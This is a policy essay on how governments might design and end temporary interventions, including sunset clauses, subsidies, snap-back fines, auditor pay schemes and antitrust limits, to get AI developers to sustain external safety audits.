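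Random checks make enforcement less expensive. A government that checks one release in ten can deter a developer from skipping an audit if the fine is at least ten times what the developer would gain by skipping it. This works only if the developer can pay the fine and one undetected violation would not be a disaster. For model weight security or limits on training, a government would need to check much more often, so it would have to save money mainly by not enforcing practices such as evaluation formats.

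Another objection is *capture*, in which companies gain influence over their regulator and use it to keep out competitors. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of a slowdown, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. A fixed audit fee is a heavier burden for a start-up than for Google, and the largest developers have the most staff to help write the rules. Temporary rules at least give legislators regular chances to look for such abuses.

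Leaving enforcement to the industry does not avoid this problem, since an industry body can exclude newcomers too, and voters have no say in who runs it. The danger also depends on what the enforcer controls. A regulator that collects incident reports has few ways to keep a competitor out of the market, while one that licenses training could shut the competitor out entirely. The case for permanent enforcement is also strongest for limits on training, so the objection is most serious there.

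Rules also go out of date. The inspectors who take ten months to detect a breach could follow their instructions perfectly and still be useless by the second year. Auditors might keep testing for last year's dangers because the law lists them, which would take up time developers need to test for new ones. Rules can also be too strict for the actual risk, as in the innovation zone that Han and colleagues found in both long and short races.

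However, self-sustaining norms also go out of date, and they can be harder to change than enforced rules. If every developer uses an old evaluation format because the others do, no developer gains by switching alone, and nobody has the authority to make them all switch. A regulator can rewrite its rule, although it may be slow.

Enforcement that is meant to be permanent may also end, because a later government can repeal the rule, as state legislatures did with motorcycle helmet laws. A practice that depends on enforcement is therefore at risk at every election. This risk is a good reason to prefer practices that developers would keep up anyway, where there is a choice. It doesn't justify ending enforcement of the others early, since that would cause the same lapse that a future repeal might.

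A government that is unsure whether a norm would survive without enforcement may pay for enforcement that nobody needs, or it may withdraw enforcement and find that developers stop complying. Withdrawing enforcement too early would do little harm in the case of system cards, because outsiders would soon notice the missing cards and the government could bring the rule back. But if developers weakened their security for model weights, the government might not find out until the weights had been stolen, and nobody can undo such a theft.

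## How should a temporary intervention be designed and ended?

A government can test whether the six developers would keep auditing without its help by first withdrawing part of that help and watching what they do. It can also arrange in advance for the help to return if audits stop. How well these measures work depends partly on the kind of intervention it started with.

### What each instrument costs and how it fails

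| Instrument | What it changes | Who pays | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited rule | Payoffs, and beliefs too if developers expect one another to obey | Developers pay for audits, the government for inspections | Developers buy token audits, or the rule ends too early |
| Temporary subsidy | Payoffs at first, and beliefs once developers see rivals auditing | Taxpayers | It is too small to start anyone, or becomes the only reason to audit |
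| Coordinated commitment | Beliefs, and payoffs only if breaking a promise is costly | Almost nobody, apart from the legal risk | Developers doubt one another, or gain by cheating |

A rule can get all developers auditing in one round, even if they don't yet trust one another. But it has to cover the right companies, because a weak rule that covers only part of the supply chain can make products less safe. A joint commitment costs far less than a rule, and developers could make one shortly before a rule ends to reassure one another that they will keep auditing.

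A government could also promise a subsidy that it hopes never to pay. Suppose it guarantees 2.1 points to any developer that audits a release while fewer than four of its rivals do. In the coordination game, each developer then does better by auditing, no matter how many rivals audit. If three or fewer do, the subsidy more than covers the loss from auditing, and if four or five do, auditing is already the better choice. All six developers therefore audit, and the government pays nothing because each has five rivals that audit.

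In the prisoner's dilemma, the same guarantee would get only four developers to audit, and the government would owe them 8.4 points every round. The amount owed would therefore help show which game the developers were in.

### Four proposals for AI companies

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers pause work together whenever tests find a sufficiently dangerous capability in any one of their models. The model's developer stops training and releasing it, and all the developers stop work on similar models. The developer then finds out why the model failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which the paper suggests should be stricter than the threshold for pausing.

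Alaga and Schuett's plan has four versions. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they sign a contract with penalties. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, which tests their models and decides when they may resume. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses. Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor offers the best balance between desirability and feasibility.

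The arrangement behind each temporary pause would have to be permanent. A developer that kept working while its rivals paused could gain a large lead, and under the contract version it could pay the penalty and continue. If developers used different auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

Mark, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes *supervised self-regulation* modeled on FINRA, the US stockbrokers' self-regulatory body. The AI industry's version could, for example, require expert testing before release. Each company would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising government agency. The companies would fund it, so it could pay market wages, and they could lend it their safety researchers. Mark acknowledges the danger of capture but argues that companies already influence policy through private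 lobbying, and that this arrangement would make their influence more formal and public. The proposal leaves many details open.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei made a related comparison with bank supervision and committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). But Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

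Recruits can also put pressure on companies, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If recruits kept asking about evaluators, a company that dropped them would lose talent, which could sustain the practice without a regulator. This pressure would work best for practices that job candidates can see.

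The rewards in Arbel's "catalytic regulation" would include tax credits for safety research, tax reductions for customers who buy certified AI systems, and preference in government purchasing. The research credit is modeled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. Congress halved that credit in 2017 but has never ended it, so the Act isn't evidence that companies would keep developing these drugs without a reward. Arbel also acknowledges that it is hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so a government might pay for the latter by mistake.

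An advantage of rewarding customers is that some hospitals might keep asking for audits after a tax reduction ended. A research credit would leave behind lasting knowledge, but it wouldn't give developers a new reason to use that knowledge.

In a *regulatory market*, the government licenses private auditors and requires AI companies to hire one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay these auditors. A thorough auditor spends 1 point on better tools and staff and catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies, while a lax one spends nothing extra and catches none. Under a "bounty", auditors receive 1.2 points for catching unsafe conduct. Under a "vigilant" incentive, they always receive 1.2 points but must return them if the government finds they missed unsafe conduct. The table shows each auditor's profit.

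| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, lax auditor | Vigilant, thorough auditor | Vigilant, lax auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Bounties fail because a thorough auditor deters the unsafe conduct it would be paid to catch. Vigilant pay works much better in the middle row, where a lax auditor loses its payment. But in the last row a lax auditor keeps the full 1.2 points, so auditors can become complacent after years of good conduct, and companies may then become unsafe again.

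A government using vigilant pay therefore can't stop paying once everyone behaves, and it needs its own inspectors to find what the auditors missed. A temporary subsidy might get the six developers into the habit of buying audits, but keeping the audits thorough would require permanent funding.

### What becomes of sunset clauses?

The simplest way to end an intervention is a *sunset clause*, which ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. A date is easy to check and gives everyone time to plan. It can also make a rule easier to pass, since opponents know they will get another chance to stop it. But two US laws show that whether legislators renew a rule can depend mainly on politics.

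In September 1994, Congress imposed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic "assault weapons" and of magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Owners could keep or sell those made before the ban. Manufacturers soon offered similar rifles without some of the prohibited features, such as bayonet mounts. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to another gun bill, but then rejected the bill. The ban lapsed that September, and manufacturers resumed making the prohibited models.

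The federal assault weapons ban left no self-sustaining norm, because manufacturers and buyers gained by going back to the banned products. It also ended before researchers could properly judge its effects. Christopher Koper's evaluation for the US Justice Department, *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004), called a definitive verdict premature, partly because so many magazines made before the ban were still in circulation.

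The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, by contrast, set up a temporary programme that is still running. Many insurers had stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* explains that Congress responded with a three-year programme. Insurers had to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government promised to share the losses from an attack. Congress renewed the programme in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and it now runs to the end of 2027.

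In 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to renew TRIA again (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The Senate passed its own version in September. Both versions would add seven years, but they differ on some thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). If either becomes law, a programme originally meant to last three years will run for 32 years.

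The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* notes that the government has never paid anything under the programme, because it has not certified any attack. Like the guarantee for auditing, the promise has supported a market at little cost so far. But insurers may still depend on it, since a very large loss is still possible. The programme lapsed for 12 days in January 2015, but that was too short to show how the market would manage without it. Webel (2019), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, still considered it unclear how the market would react to the programme's end, 17 years after it began.

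Congress has learned a little more by withdrawing support in stages. The renewals have cut the government's share of losses from 90 per cent to 80 per cent, and insurers have continued to offer cover.

Insurers and property companies wanted the insurance programme to continue, while gun manufacturers and many gun owners wanted the weapons ban to end. Similarly, an audit subsidy might continue long after developers had stopped needing it, and an audit rule they disliked might lapse before they were ready to audit without it. These two contrasting laws don't show how often either outcome occurs.

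### An exit test for external audits

A government could instead end its support once developers meet a measured condition. That condition has to depend on what developers do with less support, because a large enough subsidy or fine gets all six to audit in either game.

Suppose the government has been paying each of the six developers 2 points per audited release. It could begin by reducing the payment for everyone. The table shows a developer's payoffs when all its rivals audit.

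| Remaining subsidy | Auditing | Skipping, coordination game | Skipping, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.2 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

If nobody stops auditing when the subsidy falls to 1.2 points, the government learns only that 1.2 points is enough. It has to cut the subsidy below 1 point to tell the two games apart, and a real government wouldn't know that threshold. Brandts and Cooper's student firms similarly did well after a small cut in the bonus, but often didn't after a large one. A drop in audits would be a reason to stop cutting the subsidy, but it wouldn't prove that developers were in a prisoner's dilemma, because they might have stopped only because they expected one another to stop.

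The next step is to stop all payments and see whether at least five developers still audit. As shown earlier, five is the smallest number of auditors in this example at which each gains by continuing. If five or six continue for several rounds without other pressure, such as a pending law or lawsuit, they are probably not in a prisoner's dilemma.

Developers might also behave differently because they know they are being tested. In the coordination game, a developer that skips an audit during the unpaid trial loses 1 point. If this persuades the government to resume the subsidy, the developer gains 2 points in every later round, so it might fail the test on purpose. A company that dislikes an audit rule has the opposite incentive. It could keep complying during a trial suspension and stop once the government repeals the rule.

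A third sign would be a new developer that starts auditing without ever receiving a subsidy. The original six may continue partly because they have already paid for secure access systems and got to know their auditors. A newcomer would have to pay the full cost, so its decision to audit would suggest that auditing is worthwhile even without that head start. If it refused, the six could still continue, since five of each one's six rivals would be auditing. But one newcomer is weak evidence either way, because it might be unusually cautious or sell mainly to hospitals that insist on audits. There might also be no newcomer for years.

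A norm could pass all three parts and still collapse later. With a 5 per cent error rate, universal auditing in the coordination game lasts about 31 rounds on average. A norm that fragile would have about an 88 per cent chance of surviving a one-year trial with four rounds of releases. The government would have to watch for about 23 years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it collapse.

The test therefore needs a *snap-back*, a provision that automatically restores enforcement if compliance falls below a stated level. In this example, a fine of 3 points could return whenever fewer than five developers audit in a round. In the coordination game, this would get everyone auditing again in the next round instead of after thousands of rounds. Using a fine also removes developers' temptation to fail the test in the hope of more subsidies.

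In the prisoner's dilemma, one developer could skip every audit without triggering the fine's return, as long as the other five kept doing theirs. The fine should therefore also return if the same developer skips twice in a row.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a strong snap-back. If a participant complained that Iran was breaking the deal, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no country could use its veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Deadlock under a snap-back like this one restores the rule, whereas a deadlocked legislature lets a rule with a sunset clause lapse.

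A fine is ready to snap back only if someone is still counting audits and has the staff and legal power to collect it. If developers keep auditing only because the fine would return, the norm isn't self-sustaining, and the snap-back is a cheaper form of permanent enforcement. That may be good enough for audits, but not for practices such as protecting model weights, where one breach could do irreversible harm.

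The decision to end the rule can depend on both a date and a condition. Officials could review the rule after two years and end it only if developers had passed the test. If the rule stayed in force, legislators would have to vote on it again by a later date. This would give a norm more time if it needed it, without letting officials postpone the decision forever.

### Keeping the wrong standard

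A temporary push can also establish a bad standard. The economist Brian Arthur gives an example in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The first person to use technology A gets 10 points, and the first to use technology B gets 4. A's value rises by 1 point for every ten earlier users, and B's rises by 3. Everyone chooses A, because it is better for the first user and its lead over the untried B keeps growing. After 100 people have chosen A, the next person gets 20 points, but would have got 34 from B if those 100 had chosen B.

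Subsidizing roughly the first twenty users of B would have led to the better result. But the government would have had to know that B would improve faster, and subsidizing an inferior technology could do lasting damage in the same way.

The best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that people kept an inferior layout because typists had learned it and employers had bought the machines. This is *path dependence*, in which even minor early events affect the outcome long afterwards. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

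Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak may have been involved in them. A 1956 government study had found no advantage in retraining. They also pointed out that large employers could have bought Dvorak machines and retrained their typists without waiting for anyone else, and that some would have done so if the savings had been that large.

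QWERTY is therefore weak evidence that people get stuck with seriously inferior standards. The objection is less reassuring for audits. An employer would profit from faster typing, but a developer might not profit from a tougher audit, especially if customers couldn't tell it from an easy one.

Audits can also get worse without anyone changing them. Suppose auditors start with 100 useful tests, and each round of releases makes a tenth of those remaining obsolete. After two years of quarterly releases, only 43 would still be useful. All six developers could still pass every audit, so a government that counted audits would see a perfect record. Alaga and Schuett warn of a similar problem, in which developers run tests in ways that keep their models below the danger threshold.

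One remedy is to put the end date on the tests instead of on the duty to have an audit. Each test would expire after a year unless an independent panel renewed it, and auditors would have to propose replacements. Arbel similarly suggests updating certification requirements once or twice a year. Frequent changes, however, make it harder for developers to plan their releases and compare results over time.

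A temporary standard should also leave room for stricter ones. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal AI law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also thinks complying with such a law shouldn't protect companies from liability. Both provisions would give developers a reason to do more than the standard required. This matters for the White House accord because its signatories are to set their own minimum standards.

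### When is coordination illegal?

A coordinated commitment is relatively easy to set up, partly because it needs no new law, but antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. In his September essay, Amodei called on AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation.

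On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. The complaint relies entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs cite Anthropic's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

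*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. This is awkward for the theory of coordination, in which public declarations are the easiest way for companies to learn what others will do. Suppose a joint commitment would raise a developer's payoff from 2 to 4 points, but losing a lawsuit would reduce it by 20. Joining would then be worthwhile only if the chance of losing were below 10 per cent.

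A joint commitment to external audits would probably carry less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down, because it needn't limit what companies develop or when. The risk would grow if the companies also agreed on a minimum delay before each launch. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could make separate agreements with a third party rather than with one another, although they stress that they are not antitrust experts. This may not fully protect developers, since US courts can find an illegal agreement among competitors who coordinate through a shared partner.

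The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed government guidance. One noted that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited a Supreme Court case in which engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure and lost. The same expert preferred guidance because it is "easier to amend or withdraw" than a law.

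That flexibility suits a temporary intervention. The Justice Department could review a three-year audit agreement and state in a letter that it doesn't intend to challenge the agreement. The letter wouldn't stop customers from suing, as the four subscribers have done, but an exemption from Congress could. An existing US law offers a middle course, under which joint research ventures that notify the government face only actual damages, instead of triple damages, if they lose an antitrust suit. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

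A broad antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration used that term for the companies' request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

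A time-limited audit rule would avoid most of this difficulty, because developers can each obey a law without making agreements with each other. Even the plaintiffs say they don't object to AI companies asking the government to regulate them.
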